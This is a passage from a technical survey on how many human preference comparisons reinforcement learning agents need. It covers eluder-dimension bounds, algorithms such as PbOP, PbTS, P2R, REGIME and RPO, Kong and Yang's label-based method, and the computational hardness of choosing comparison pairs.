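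Let K be the smallest whole number that is at least 4β²/ε², or 1 if β is 0. The first step shows that no question depends on K separate groups, so the agent has asked at most K·dim(F, ε) questions. K is at most 4β²/ε² + 1.

The factor 4β²/ε² comes from noise. With exact answers, β would be 0 and the agent would ask at most dim(F, ε) questions. *Eluder-based Regret for Stochastic Contextual MDPs* (2022) proves a version in which the set changes only between episodes of H steps, with H in place of the 1. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) starts from the same definition and adds a variant that bounds the accumulated squared uncertainty instead of the number of times the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

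The argument makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. They could be the trajectories of a million episodes, chosen by an algorithm that is still learning how cartons slip. The number of questions grows with the number of episodes only through β, which usually contains a logarithm of the number of episodes.

### Why comparisons need the difference class

This argument doesn't work for comparisons if F is the reward class itself, because comparisons can't detect a constant added to all rewards. If two reward functions consistent with the answers so far differ by a constant larger than ε, an agent that asks whenever such functions disagree by more than ε will never stop asking.

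Wu and Sun therefore use the difference class. For each candidate reward r, it contains the function that maps a pair of trajectories to r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰). Rewards that differ only by a constant give the same function in this class, so the agent no longer has to tell them apart. The comparisons only need to make the learned reward accurate about differences between whole trajectories, not about individual states and actions.

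The radius β follows from the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If two rewards assign differences x and x′ to a pair of trajectories, the probabilities they predict for the answer differ by at least |x − x′|/κ, because the slope of σ is never below 1/κ. With M candidate rewards, standard results on maximum likelihood keep the sum of squared probability gaps between the best fit and the true reward at order log M. The sum of squared gaps in reward is at most κ² times larger. So β² is of order κ² log M, and the counting argument gives

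κ² · log M · dim(difference class, ε) / ε²

comparisons. For an infinite class, a covering number or a similar quantity replaces M. For linear rewards, log M and the eluder dimension are both of order d up to logarithms, and the result is κ²d²/ε², the same as REGIME's count.

Moving from rewards to differences costs nothing in the linear case. The difference of two linear rewards is linear in φ(τ¹) − φ(τ⁰), with the same d weights. For general classes the cost can be large. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, study algorithms that compare every trajectory with one fixed trajectory τ₀. The difference r(τ) − r(τ₀) is then the reward plus an unknown constant between −H and 0, so they enlarge the reward class by all such constants. They bound the dimension of the enlarged class by

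216 · H · dim(reward class, ε/2)^1.5 / ε.

The proof takes a long sequence of mutually surprising inputs, each with its own constant, divides the range of constants into narrow intervals, and keeps only the inputs from the fullest interval. The constant hardly varies among these inputs, so they nearly form a surprising sequence for the original class, which limits their number to about nine times the dimension of that class. Small errors in the constant add up over the sequence, so the intervals have to be narrower than ε divided by a multiple of √dim. The number of intervals is therefore proportional to H√dim/ε, and multiplying it by the number of inputs per interval gives the exponent 1.5 of dim.

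In a linear problem the constant is one more weight, so Wang and colleagues replace d by d + 1. For a general class with eluder dimension 8, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the bound is nearly a million comparisons, or about 4,500 without the factor of 216. This is only an upper limit, and most classes may need far fewer.

The printed proof is also narrower than the definition. The definition lets the two functions that disagree differ from input to input, but the proof keeps one of them fixed throughout the sequence. This is enough for the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, where one of the two is always the true reward. The proof doesn't carry over directly to algorithms in which both trajectories change from one question to the next, because the "constant" is then different for each pair.

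### An algorithm that asks every time

Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, was an early method with guarantees for general classes. It models preferences directly, without a reward, using a class of functions that each give the probability that one trajectory beats another. The only condition on these functions is that the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1. PbOP fits a function to the answers by least squares and keeps the set of functions close to the best fit, as in the counting argument. The exploration bonus for a pair of trajectories is the largest disagreement within this set about that pair.

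PbOP also keeps a similar set of transition models. Ordinary algorithms for general function classes test a transition model by how well it predicts the value of the next state. PbOP has no rewards from which to compute values, so for each state and action it uses the value function on which the remaining models disagree most. As in the coupled loop, it then runs the two remaining candidate policies whose trajectories have the largest total bonus.

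Over K rounds, its regret is at most of order

√(d_P·H·K·log N_P) + √(d_T·K·log N_T),

where d_P and d_T are the eluder dimensions of the transition class and the preference class, and N_P and N_T are their covering numbers. Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears. But PbOP asks for a comparison in every round, so the person pays for both terms. An average shortfall of ε takes on the order of

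(H·d_P·log N_P + d_T·log N_T) / ε²

comparisons. If both classes are linear, with 100 weights for the transitions, eight for the preferences and 20 steps, the first term is about 200,000/ε² and the second about 64/ε². More than 99.9% of the answers pay for knowledge that the person can't supply.

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that, in the linear case, no algorithm can remove the transition term from the regret. But the number of comparisons doesn't have to include that term. PbOP already computes the disagreement about each pair, so it could skip the comparison whenever that disagreement is at most ε. By the counting argument, it would then use only on the order of d_T·log N_T/ε² comparisons, and each skipped comparison would add about ε to the regret.

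### Asking only when sampled rewards disagree

Like PR-LSVI, Wu and Sun's second algorithm, PbTS, requests a comparison only if two sampled reward functions differ by more than ε, on average, in the reward gap they assign to the two trajectories. But PbTS samples the reward functions from a prior that it updates after each comparison, so the rewards need not be linear.

The expected number of questions over T rounds is at most of the order of the smaller of two terms:

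- κ²·ι·dim₂/ε²
- κ·√(T·ι)·dim₁/ε

Here ι is the logarithm of the class's bracketing number, which is the number of pairs of close lower and upper functions needed to enclose every function in the class. For a finite class, ι is at most log M. The quantity dim₂ is the eluder dimension of the difference class, as defined above, at scale ε/2. The term containing dim₂ is the result of the counting argument with the largest disagreement replaced by the posterior average.

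dim₁ is the same dimension with sums of absolute differences in place of the root of summed squares. The sum of absolute values is never smaller than the root of the summed squares, so fewer pairs of functions count as nearly agreeing, and surprises are rarer. dim₁ is therefore at most dim₂. The price is the factor √T. Consistent rewards have a bounded sum of squared differences over the judged pairs, but over n pairs their absolute differences can add up to √n times the root of that bound. Wu and Sun bound n by T.

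The term with dim₁ is smaller only if dim₁/dim₂ is less than κ√ι/(ε√T). Under the rule ε = T^(−β), this threshold is κ√ι·T^(β−1/2), which shrinks as T grows unless β = 1/2. Wu and Sun would like a bound proportional to dim₁/ε² but leave it open. Their argument seems to allow an intermediate bound. Only pairs that the person judged contribute to the sum of absolute differences, so the number of questions n can replace T under the square root. Then n is at most of order κ√(n·ι)·dim₁/ε. Solving for n gives κ²·ι·dim₁²/ε², which doesn't contain T and is smaller than the term with dim₂ whenever dim₁² is less than dim₂.

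Even for a simple class, the bounds are uninformative until the number of rounds is large. With about 22,000 candidate rewards (so ι is 10), dim₂ = 8, total rewards up to 1 and β = 1/4, the term with dim₂ is about 2,070·√T. It falls below T, the number of questions an agent would ask by asking every round, only after about 4.3 million rounds. The bounds are also averages over environments drawn from the prior, so they don't cover a person whose taste the prior rules out.

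### Comparing everything with one trajectory

Wang and colleagues use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and place an interface, Preference-to-Reward (P2R), between it and the people who compare trajectories. P2R first records one trajectory τ₀ from a random policy. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R checks whether r(τ) − r(τ₀) is the same, to within 2ε₀, under every reward function consistent with the earlier comparisons. If it is, P2R returns that difference. If not, people compare τ with τ₀ m times, and P2R estimates r(τ) − r(τ₀) from how often they prefer τ.

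The count follows from a special case of the argument above. With

m of order D·log(D/δ)·κ²/ε₀²

repetitions, where D is the eluder dimension of the reward class with added constants, each estimate is accurate to ε₀/(4√D). The radius is then so small that every trajectory that triggers questions is a genuine surprise, and there can be at most D of them. The total is D·m, or κ²D²/ε₀² up to logarithms.

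For D = 9, ε₀ = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and rewards up to 1, the formula for m gives about 480,000 repetitions, ignoring constant factors. The questions about one trajectory don't depend on each other's answers, so many people can answer them at once, and the learning algorithm has to wait for answers at most nine times. But the analysis requires independent answers, and a person who has just compared τ with τ₀ will probably give the same answer if asked again.

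How small ε₀ must be depends on how much reward error the learning algorithm tolerates. If the algorithm still finds an ε-optimal policy when every reward is off by up to g, then ε₀ can be g/2, and the number of comparisons is of order κ²D²/g². The number of episodes is the same as with known rewards and doesn't affect this bound, so the bound is the same for an algorithm that has the same tolerance but needs ten times as many episodes.

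The number of comparisons can still depend on the environment through the tolerance g. For GOLF, an algorithm for general value functions, g shrinks as the Bellman–eluder dimension grows. This dimension measures the difficulty of the whole learning problem, including the transitions, and the comparison count for P2R with GOLF is proportional to it. Wang and colleagues also show how to give any algorithm a tolerance of 1/C, where C is the number of episodes it uses, but the count is then κ²D²C². This grows with the square of the number of episodes, which is worse than one comparison per episode. The claim that the comparisons don't scale with the episodes therefore holds for algorithms that tolerate errors without this conversion.

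For general classes, the dimension D depends on ε₀. If we insert the bound with the exponent 1.5 and ignore constants, D² contributes another factor of 1/ε₀², so the number of comparisons grows like 1/ε₀⁴, compared with 1/ε₀² for linear rewards.

The following table compares the three algorithms when the rewards (for PbOP, the preference probabilities) are linear in d features. It omits constants and logarithms, and d_P is the number of transition features. P2R runs here on OMLE, which keeps every environment model that fits the observations nearly as well as the best one. OMLE tolerates errors up to about ε/√d.

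| Algorithm | When it asks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| PbOP | in every round | (H·d_P² + d²)/ε² |
| PbTS | when sampled rewards disagree by more than ε on average | κ²d²/ε² |
| P2R with OMLE | when consistent rewards disagree about a trajectory, then m times | κ²d³/ε² |

Wang and colleagues attribute the extra factor of d to their use of the learning algorithm as a black box. They also give a version of OMLE that learns directly from comparisons, in which the number of comparisons needed to learn the reward grows linearly with D. That version uses new comparisons in every round, so its total again includes those made during the rounds needed to learn the transitions.

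### Classes the eluder dimension handles badly

All these bounds assume that the class contains the person's reward, and they are useful only if the class's eluder dimension is small. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* warns that this dimension can be quite large in general. The class with one favourite among 1,000 drinks has a large dimension and is hard to learn, because comparing two drinks gives no information about which of the other 998 might be the favourite. The person therefore has to judge hundreds of pairs whatever method the agent uses.

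Simple neural networks contain such classes. Consider a network with a single unit that outputs max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ − ½), where the weights w and the input x are vectors of length 1 in 100 dimensions. The output is ½ if x = w, and 0 if the angle between x and w is 60 degrees or more. In 100 dimensions, there are more than a million directions at least 60 degrees apart from each other. If w can be any of them, each network outputs ½ for its own direction and 0 for all the others. The eluder dimension is therefore more than a million for any ε below ½, although each network has only 100 weights. Christiano and colleagues trained a much larger network as their reward model on 700 answers, and it worked reasonably well. The eluder dimension can't explain that success, which suggests that the worst case in its definition is far from what happens with real tasks and networks.

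Other classes have a large dimension even though the problem is easy. Suppose there are 1,000 levels of sweetness, and the person gives a drink 1 if its sweetness reaches some unknown threshold and 0 otherwise. If the levels are presented in descending order, then at each level k, the thresholds k and k + 1 agree on all sweeter drinks but disagree on this one. Every level therefore adds one to the dimension, which is 1,000.

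An agent that can choose its questions can find the threshold by binary search, without needing 1,000 surprises. It first compares a drink of medium sweetness with an unsweetened one that is certain to be worth 0. The person prefers the sweeter drink 73% of the time if it reaches the threshold and 50% of the time if it doesn't, so about 110 answers settle which case applies, with about a 0.5% chance of error. The agent then moves halfway up or down and repeats. Ten rounds, or about 1,100 comparisons, find the threshold with at most a 5% chance of error overall. An agent that asked whenever a trajectory surprised it could need about that many answers for every level.

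The eluder dimension bounds the number of comparisons needed when the learning algorithm determines which trajectories appear, as in PbTS and P2R. This bound can be much larger than the number needed when the comparisons are well chosen.

### Exploring first with a general class

REGIME's theorem requires linear rewards because its proof uses expected feature vectors, an uncertainty matrix and its determinant. Wang and colleagues also group REGIME with results for tabular or linear problems.

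The counting argument suggests a replacement for all three, at least when the agent knows the transitions. The width of a pair of trajectories is the largest disagreement on that pair between two functions in the difference class whose squared differences on the pairs chosen so far add up to at most 4β². The width depends on which pairs the agent has chosen but not on the person's answers, so the agent can measure disagreement without any answers.

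If transitions are deterministic, the agent can repeatedly choose the pair with the largest width. As in REGIME's proof, if some width still exceeds ε at the end, every chosen pair had a width above ε when the agent chose it. The counting argument limits how often this can happen, so after about (4β²/ε² + 1)·dim choices, every width is at most ε. The agent can then ask all its questions at once. With high probability, the true reward and the best fit are within the required distance, so they assign any two trajectories reward differences within ε of each other, and the best policy for the fitted reward is ε-optimal. With β² of order κ² log M, this takes as many comparisons as the dim₂ term in PbTS's bound, but the agent never waits for answers between questions.

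When transitions are random, the agent can choose policies but not trajectories, so it would have to pick the pair of policies with the largest expected width. The trajectories it draws may have smaller widths, and a full proof has to bound the difference. When the transitions are also unknown, the agent needs a reward-free exploration method accurate enough to estimate the expected width of every pair of policies. A complete theorem would have to combine these steps for a general transition class. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) states that its method of choosing comparisons extends beyond linear rewards. But the method is for one-step problems, such as choosing a language model's response to a prompt, where there are no transitions to learn, and it picks each comparison after seeing the previous answers.

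Exploring first also requires more episodes. Wang and colleagues argue that learning the full reward before running the reinforcement learning algorithm requires solving an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. In the tabular case, P2R avoids the extra factor of |S| that reward-free exploration adds to the number of episodes.

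## Can the number of questions stay fixed however accurate the policy must be?

Every bound so far on the number of questions needed for an ε-optimal policy grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving the allowed error at least quadruples the bound. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) proves a bound that depends on neither ε nor the number of states. Its agent explores without a reward, as in REGIME, and then asks on the order of H·dim²/Δ² questions, where dim measures the complexity of the person's answers and Δ measures their reliability. The questions aren't comparisons, though, and the proof relies on that.

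### What the person labels

The agent shows a single state and action, and the person labels the action good or bad. In Kong and Yang's example, a robot learns a backflip, and the person gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let f*(z) be the probability that the person answers "good" about the state-action pair z. The reward of z is 1 when f*(z) is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. An action that the person calls good 51% of the time therefore has the same reward as one that they call good 99% of the time.

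The answers are noisy, but Kong and Yang assume a margin. There must be a Δ > 0 such that

|f*(z) − 1/2| > Δ for every state-action pair z.

Statisticians call this condition Massart noise, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses it for ordinary classification. If an expert gives the right label at least 80% of the time, Δ is about 0.3. The condition fails if the person is undecided on even one pair.

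The agent also needs a class F of candidate functions that contains f*. The quantity dim is the larger of the eluder dimension of F and the logarithm of its covering number, with the logarithmic dependence on scale divided out. For linear and logistic functions of d features, dim is of order d.

### The two phases

In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes, and its only reward is a bonus for rarely visited state-action pairs. For each step h, it pools the K pairs it visited at that step. The second phase requires no additional episodes.

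1. **Measure disagreement.** The bonus b(z) of a pair z is the largest difference |f(z) − f′(z)| between two functions in F whose squared differences, summed over the pairs chosen so far, come to at most β².
2. **Choose greedily.** The agent adds the pair with the largest bonus to its list, recomputes the bonuses, and continues until it has N pairs for that step.
3. **Ask.** The person labels all the pairs on the list.
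4. **Fit.** The agent finds the function f̃ in F with the smallest squared error on the labels.
5. **Round.** It replaces f̃ by a function f̂ from a finite list that has a member within Δ/2 of every function in F. The learned reward of z is 1 if f̂(z) is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise.
6. **Plan.** It computes a policy from the learned reward and the recorded transitions.

Choosing which examples to label from a large unlabelled collection is called pool-based active learning. As in REGIME, the choice doesn't depend on the answers, so the person can give all the labels in one batch.

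When there are too many states for a table, the agent replaces the action it took with a random one before adding a pair to the pool. The person may then have to judge a movement that the arm never made.

### Why the count contains no ε

The counting argument for the eluder dimension allows at most (4β²/Δ² + 1)·dim choices with a bonus above Δ/2, and β² is of order dim + log(1/δ), up to logarithms. The agent always takes the pair with the largest bonus, so after

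N of order (dim² + dim·log(1/δ))/Δ²

choices, every bonus is at most Δ/2. With high probability, f* and f̃ are close on the labelled pairs, so they differ by at most Δ/2 on every pair in the pool. Rounding adds at most another Δ/2. Since f*(z) is more than Δ away from 1/2, f̂(z) lies on the same side of 1/2, and the learned reward is exactly right on the whole pool. The size of the pool doesn't matter. Repeating this for each of the H steps gives the total of H·dim²/Δ².

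If the person calls a movement good 80% of the time and the agent estimates 70%, the learned reward is still 1. That is correct, so more answers can't improve it. REGIME instead estimates weights on a continuous scale, where some error always remains.

A smaller ε therefore requires only more episodes. With a table of states, Kong and Yang need on the order of

H⁴|S||A|/ε² + H³|S|²|A|/ε

of them. The leading term contains |S| only once, although exploration that must serve every reward needs |S|². The exact labels explain the saving, because the agent plans with the person's true reward, which doesn't depend on the episodes it happened to collect. For pairs that it never visited, the planner assumes the highest possible value, so their labels have no effect.

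For linear Markov decision processes, the proof also requires non-negative features, which let the agent treat each next state as a draw from one of d hidden sources. A reward function that makes no mistakes on m draws from a source is wrong about a new draw with probability of order dim/m, so correct labels on the pool carry over to states outside it. The guarantee requires |A|²d⁵·dim³·H⁴/ε² episodes. With 10 actions, 10 steps, d = dim = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2.6 × 10¹⁸, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

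These results are consistent with the 1/ε² lower bound. In the example of the juice lover and the milk lover, the person preferred the right drink with a probability of only about 1/2 + ε/2, so the margin was about ε/2 and shrank as the required accuracy increased. Substituting Δ = ε/2 into Kong and Yang's bound gives 4H·dim²/ε². The assumption of a fixed Δ excludes such nearly indifferent people.

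The factor 1/Δ² can't disappear in the same way. The divergence argument that gave the lower bound shows that telling a pair with f* = 0.55 from one with f* = 0.45 takes at least 132 answers at a 5% chance of error. For 0.8 against 0.2, the minimum is only three or four.

### An example with ten steps

With H = 10 and dim = 20, the formula H·dim²/Δ² gives about 44,000 labels for Δ = 0.3 and 1.6 million for Δ = 0.05. At four seconds per label, the first takes about 49 hours of continuous answering and the second about 74 days. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical bound with ε in place of Δ.

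| Labels, without constants and logarithms | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.3 | 44,000 | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| Δ = 0.05 | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| H·dim²/ε² | 400,000 | 40 million | 4 billion |

The fixed count is smaller whenever ε is below Δ. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the agent's episodes rise from about 10¹¹ at ε = 0.1 to about 2 × 10¹² at ε = 0.01, while the person does no extra work. The theorem also contains a factor of log²(dim), which is about 9 here, and an unspecified constant. (The proof seems to need log²N instead, which adds a dependence on log(1/Δ).)

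Kong and Yang ran a simulation with two steps, 20 states, five features and simulated answers with Δ = 0.05. After 2,000 exploration steps, about 150 labels were enough for a 0.01-optimal policy, far fewer than the 20,000 the formula gives. A 0.02-optimal policy took about 70 labels with the greedy choice and about 200 with random picks from the pool. With 100 labels, the average error was 0.05 for Δ = 0.02 and 0.005 for Δ = 0.1. Kong and Yang set the margin by removing states that violated it, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when some pairs are nearly tied.

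As with REGIME, the count depends on the size of the environment after all if every state-action pair has its own unrelated reward.

### Unknown margins, finer rewards and rare close calls

The algorithm needs Δ as an input. If Δ is unknown, the agent can start with a guess of 1/2 and halve it until f̃ differs from 1/2 by more than half the guess on every pair in the pool. (The printed pseudocode has this inequality reversed.) The last guess is at least Δ/2, and each halving quadruples the work, so all the attempts together take at most about 5.3 times as much work as a single run with the true Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. For Δ = 0.05, the person answers at most five batches of questions.

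Kong and Yang also extend the result to graded rewards 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, where the person picks a grade and the average grade must stay more than Δ away from the boundaries between grades. The boundaries are 1/n apart, so Δ must be below 1/(2n). With n = 10, the example above needs more than 1.6 million labels. If the grades approximate a continuous reward, the number of labels depends on 1/ε² again. To keep the total rounding error over H steps small enough for an ε-optimal policy, n has to be about H/ε, which makes 1/Δ² more than 4H²/ε².

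A weaker assumption allows close calls if they are rare. Under the low-noise condition, also called Tsybakov noise, the probability that a policy meets a pair with |f*(z) − 1/2| ≤ x at a given step is below c·x^α, whatever the policy, for some constant c and an α between 0 and 1. Kong and Yang run the same algorithm with Δ = (cK)^(−1/α), which keeps all but a logarithmic number of close calls out of the pool. But K grows like 1/ε², so the bound on the number of labels becomes

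H·dim²·(H⁸|S|²|A|²/ε⁴ + H⁶|S|⁴|A|²/ε²)^(1/α)

for tabular problems. Even in the best case, α = 1, it grows like 1/ε⁴ and contains |S|⁴. Both advantages of the main theorem are gone.

The loss seems partly avoidable. The proof makes almost every label in the pool correct, but wrong labels reduce a policy's value only slightly if it rarely encounters them. With Δ = (ε/(2cH))^(1/α), any policy encounters a close call with probability at most ε/(2H) per step, so wrong labels change its value by at most ε/2. Ignoring planning errors, the number of questions would be H·dim²·(2cH/ε)^(2/α), which doesn't depend on |S| but still depends on ε, growing like 1/ε² for α = 1. The paper doesn't state this result as a theorem.

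### Labels for recorded episodes

The agent doesn't have to explore at all if someone has already recorded enough episodes. In this offline version, it chooses pairs from the records, and the person labels them as before. It then plans pessimistically, like the agent of Li and colleagues. The number of labels is again of order H·dim²/Δ². For tabular problems, the policy's shortfall is at most

2H·√(|S|·log(|S||A|HK/δ)) · E[Σ_h 1/√(N_h(s_h, a_h) + 1)],

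where N_h(s, a) counts how often the records contain the pair at step h, and the average runs over the trajectories of the best policy. Only the pairs that the best policy visits matter. If its route leads to a carton at the back of the table and no recorded episode goes there, no number of labels can make up for the missing data.

### Does the argument carry over to trajectory comparisons?

Kong and Yang's proof would apply directly to comparisons if, for every pair of trajectories, the probability that the person prefers one of them differed from 1/2 by more than a fixed Δ. No fixed Δ satisfies this when rewards are continuous. Among 1,000 trajectories with total rewards between 0 and 1, at least two have rewards within 1/999 of each other. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the person prefers the better one with probability at most about 0.50025, so Δ is at most about 0.00025 and 1/Δ²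 is at least about 16 million. The smallest difference shrinks as the pool grows, and the pool has to grow as ε falls.

A simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) gives an idea of how many extra queries near-ties require. The best of three query-selection methods needed about 413 queries to predict preferences with 10% error on a test set balanced across reward gaps. On test pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.08, it needed about 50.

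When transitions are random, an agent that knew the winner of every comparison might still not know the best policy, because error-free answers don't show how large a difference is. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) bounds the number of queries about trajectory pairs when all answers are true, in which case near-ties do no harm. But its guarantee concerns how often the learned reward mispredicts a preference, not how much value a policy loses. In Kong and Yang's setting, a correct label is the reward itself.

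Rewards in whole units would avoid this problem. Suppose a delivered drink is worth 1 and a collision with the pan is worth −1. Two trajectories then differ by a whole number between −2 and 2, and the person prefers the first with probability 0.12, 0.27, 0.5, 0.73 or 0.88. Ties are harmless because 0.5 is one of the permitted values. An estimate of the probability within 0.075 of the truth identifies the difference exactly, so the number of comparisons wouldn't depend on ε. This is an inference from Kong and Yang's argument, and a full proof would still have to extend the result from the pool to unseen trajectories. The permitted values also get closer together as differences grow. If differences can reach 10, the estimate must be accurate to about 0.00004.

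The number of comparisons can also stay fixed as ε shrinks if there is a gap between the best policies and the rest. Suppose the policy set is finite and every suboptimal policy falls short of the best by at least g. Any policy that loses less than g is then optimal, so REGIME can run with a target accuracy just below g. By the theorem of Zhan and colleagues, this takes on the order of κ²d²/g² comparisons for every ε smaller than g. With d = 20, κ = 5.09 and g = 0.2, that is about 260,000. The number of episodes also stops growing once ε is below g.

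But using the gap requires knowing g, and g is often tiny. If two policies differ only in what the arm does when a carton balances on its edge, which happens once in a million episodes, their values differ by at most a millionth of the largest total reward. The gap helps only when ε is smaller than g.

A gap between actions doesn't shrink when a situation is rare, and theorems that assume such a gap do bound the number of comparisons. If the gap is Δ in every situation, AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, needs on the order of dim²/Δ² comparisons, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. Near-ties between two bad actions don't increase this number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) obtains d²/Δ² for linear rewards, independent of the number of actions and rounds. Its algorithm requests a comparison only when its uncertainty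 about the two actions exceeds a threshold of order Δ/√d. Below the threshold, the error in the estimated reward difference is smaller than Δ, so the action that looks best is the best. The algorithm needs to know Δ, and its regret counts only one of the two actions it plays, since it picks the other at random.

These theorems concern single actions, mostly in one-step problems, and not whole trajectories. They also weaken when the best action often leads by only a small margin. Without a uniform gap, the bound of Sekhari and colleagues has an additional term of order T_x²/A, where A is the number of actions and T_x is the number of rounds in which the best action leads by x or less. With ten actions and a million rounds, this term alone exceeds the number of rounds once T_x is about 0.3% of them.

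## Can the best comparisons be found with feasible computation?

The counts for REGIME assume that the agent can find, among all pairs of policies, the pair with the largest ‖φ̂(π⁰) − φ̂(π¹)‖. LPbRL, the coupled loop of Pacchiano and colleagues, needs a similar search in every round. Neither search can try every policy, because even an environment with only 10 states, 3 actions and 10 steps has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, deterministic policies.

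Ordinary reinforcement learning has just as many policies to consider, but dynamic programming avoids searching through them all by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state separately. Wu and Sun object that dynamic programming can't find the pair that REGIME and LPbRL need, and that no efficient substitute is known. They also object to keeping a list of the policies that could still be best, because the list can be exponentially long. This objection applies to LPbRL but not to REGIME, which never discards a policy.

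### Why dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming needs an objective that is a sum of rewards, one per step. Suppose one policy of the pair always moves the arm at normal speed, and the other moves it fast (+1) or slowly (−1) in each of two steps. The only feature is the sum of these two numbers, and the agent has no comparisons yet, so the squared norm is the square of the sum.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum | Squared norm |
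|---|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | 2 | 4 |
| fast | slow | 0 | 0 |
| slow | fast | 0 | 0 |
| slow | slow | −2 | 4 |

Adding up rewards for single steps can't produce the last column. If it could, the totals for fast-fast and slow-slow would have the same sum as the totals for the two mixed rows, because both sums would contain the same four step rewards. But one sum is 8 and the other is 0. Whether "fast" is the right choice in step 2 depends on what the arm did in step 1.

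Adding the running sum to the state would fix this example, but the fix fails when episodes are random, because the norm applies to the average over all episodes. Suppose each episode takes place at breakfast or at dinner with equal probability, and the arm picks one speed for the whole episode. The squared norm is 1 if the policy picks the same speed at both meals and 0 if it doesn't. The best speed at breakfast therefore depends on what the arm would do at dinner, although no episode contains both meals.

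### How hard the search is

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call the search intractable even in tabular problems with known transitions. They take this claim from *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020), which studies an agent that receives the total reward of each trajectory as a number. The first algorithm in that paper picks the policy that maximises estimated value plus a multiple of a norm. The norm is a convex function of how often the policy visits each state-action pair, and these frequencies form a convex set. Maximising a convex function over a convex set is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Efroni and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Atamtürk and Gómez for the NP-hardness.

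A short construction shows that the particular sets that come from decision processes are not easy, which a general result of this kind does not settle. Take any network of n points joined by lines, and let each point be a meal. Each episode takes place at one randomly chosen meal, where the arm serves juice or milk. Each line has one feature. At the meal at one end of the line, the feature is +1 for juice and −1 for milk. At the other end the signs are reversed, and at all other meals the feature is 0.

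Averaged over episodes, a line's feature is 0 if the policy serves the same drink at both ends and ±2/n if it serves different drinks. The squared length of φ(π) is therefore 4/n² times the number of lines with different drinks at their ends. The two policies that differ most serve opposite drinks at every meal, and each splits the points into two groups with as many lines as possible between them. Finding this split is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. So the first choice REGIME makes can be infeasible to compute, even with one step, two actions and known transitions.

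The construction needs many features. With few features, the agent can search for a nearly optimal pair by trying many random directions. The norm of a vector x is the largest value of ⟨v, x⟩ over all directions v of unit length in the dual norm. For a fixed v, finding the best pair takes two ordinary planning problems, one that maximises ⟨v, φ(π)⟩ and one that minimises it. With eight features, about 3,200 random directions contain, with 95% probability, one within 26 degrees of the best. That direction gives a pair with at least 90% of the largest norm, which would raise REGIME's number of comparisons by about a quarter. But if each of 20 steps has its own eight weights, there are 160 dimensions, and the probability that a random direction comes that close is below 10⁻⁵⁸.

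The search is also easy when there are few enough candidates to check them all. Das and colleagues' method for one-step problems uses almost the same rule as REGIME. It computes the uncertainty of every pair of actions in each situation and picks the most uncertain pair. With 1,000 prompts and ten responses to each, it would check 45,000 pairs.

### A random reward instead of the best pair

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give up the search for the best pair. Their algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), repeats four steps:

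1. The agent fits the reward weights to all answers so far.
2. It draws random weights θ̃ from a Gaussian distribution with covariance β²V⁻¹. V is λI plus the sum of xxᵀ over the judged pairs, and β is a bound on the error of the fitted weights. As in PR-LSVI, the algorithm of Wu and Sun, the noise is largest in poorly measured directions.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning solver finds a near-optimal policy for the reward with weights θ̃.
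4. The agent runs this policy and the previous round's policy once each, and a person compares the two trajectories.

RPO has two forms. The low-regret form centres the Gaussian on the fitted weights, so the policies improve as the estimate does. The pure-exploration form centres it on zero, so the random reward doesn't depend on the person's preferences and only sends the agent in a poorly measured direction. After the last round, the agent averages all the fitted weights and calls the solver once more.

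PR-LSVI's guarantee covers only linear Markov decision processes, whereas RPO can be used in any environment for which a solver exists. Efroni and colleagues had already replaced their infeasible search with a random reward. In their analysis, this raises the regret bound for known transitions by a factor of √(|S||A|), or 100 with 1,000 states and 10 actions.

To see why a random reward is good enough, let f(θ) be the largest value of ⟨θ, φ(π) − φ(π′)⟩ over all policies π, where π′ is the previous policy. The solver can compute f for any θ. The policy that differs most from π′ belongs to the θ that maximises f over the ellipsoid ‖θ‖ ≤ β, with the norm taken under V. Since f is convex, this maximum lies on the surface, and f is at least as large everywhere beyond the plane that touches the ellipsoid there. A Gaussian draw lands beyond the plane with a probability of about 16%, the chance that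 a standard normal variable exceeds 1. (The proof uses a lower bound of 8.6%.)

The random weights are a good choice in only some rounds, and they are also too long. In d dimensions, a Gaussian draw has about √d times the radius of the ellipsoid. Even in a good round, the squared norm of the chosen difference may therefore be smaller than the best possible by a factor of about d. This is the source of the third d in the main result for pure exploration, which needs on the order of

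κd³/ε²

rounds for an ε-optimal policy. The other factors have the same two sources as in REGIME's proof. The low-regret form has regret of order √(κd³T) up to logarithms, whereas PR-LSVI has d³ in place of d^(3/2). The regret counts only the policies that RPO runs for comparisons, however. If the solver learns by practising on a real arm, its bad episodes don't appear in the bound.

The hidden constants are large. With eight features, total rewards within a range of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the proof's explicit bound on the loss is about 330 after a million rounds, although no policy can lose more than 1.

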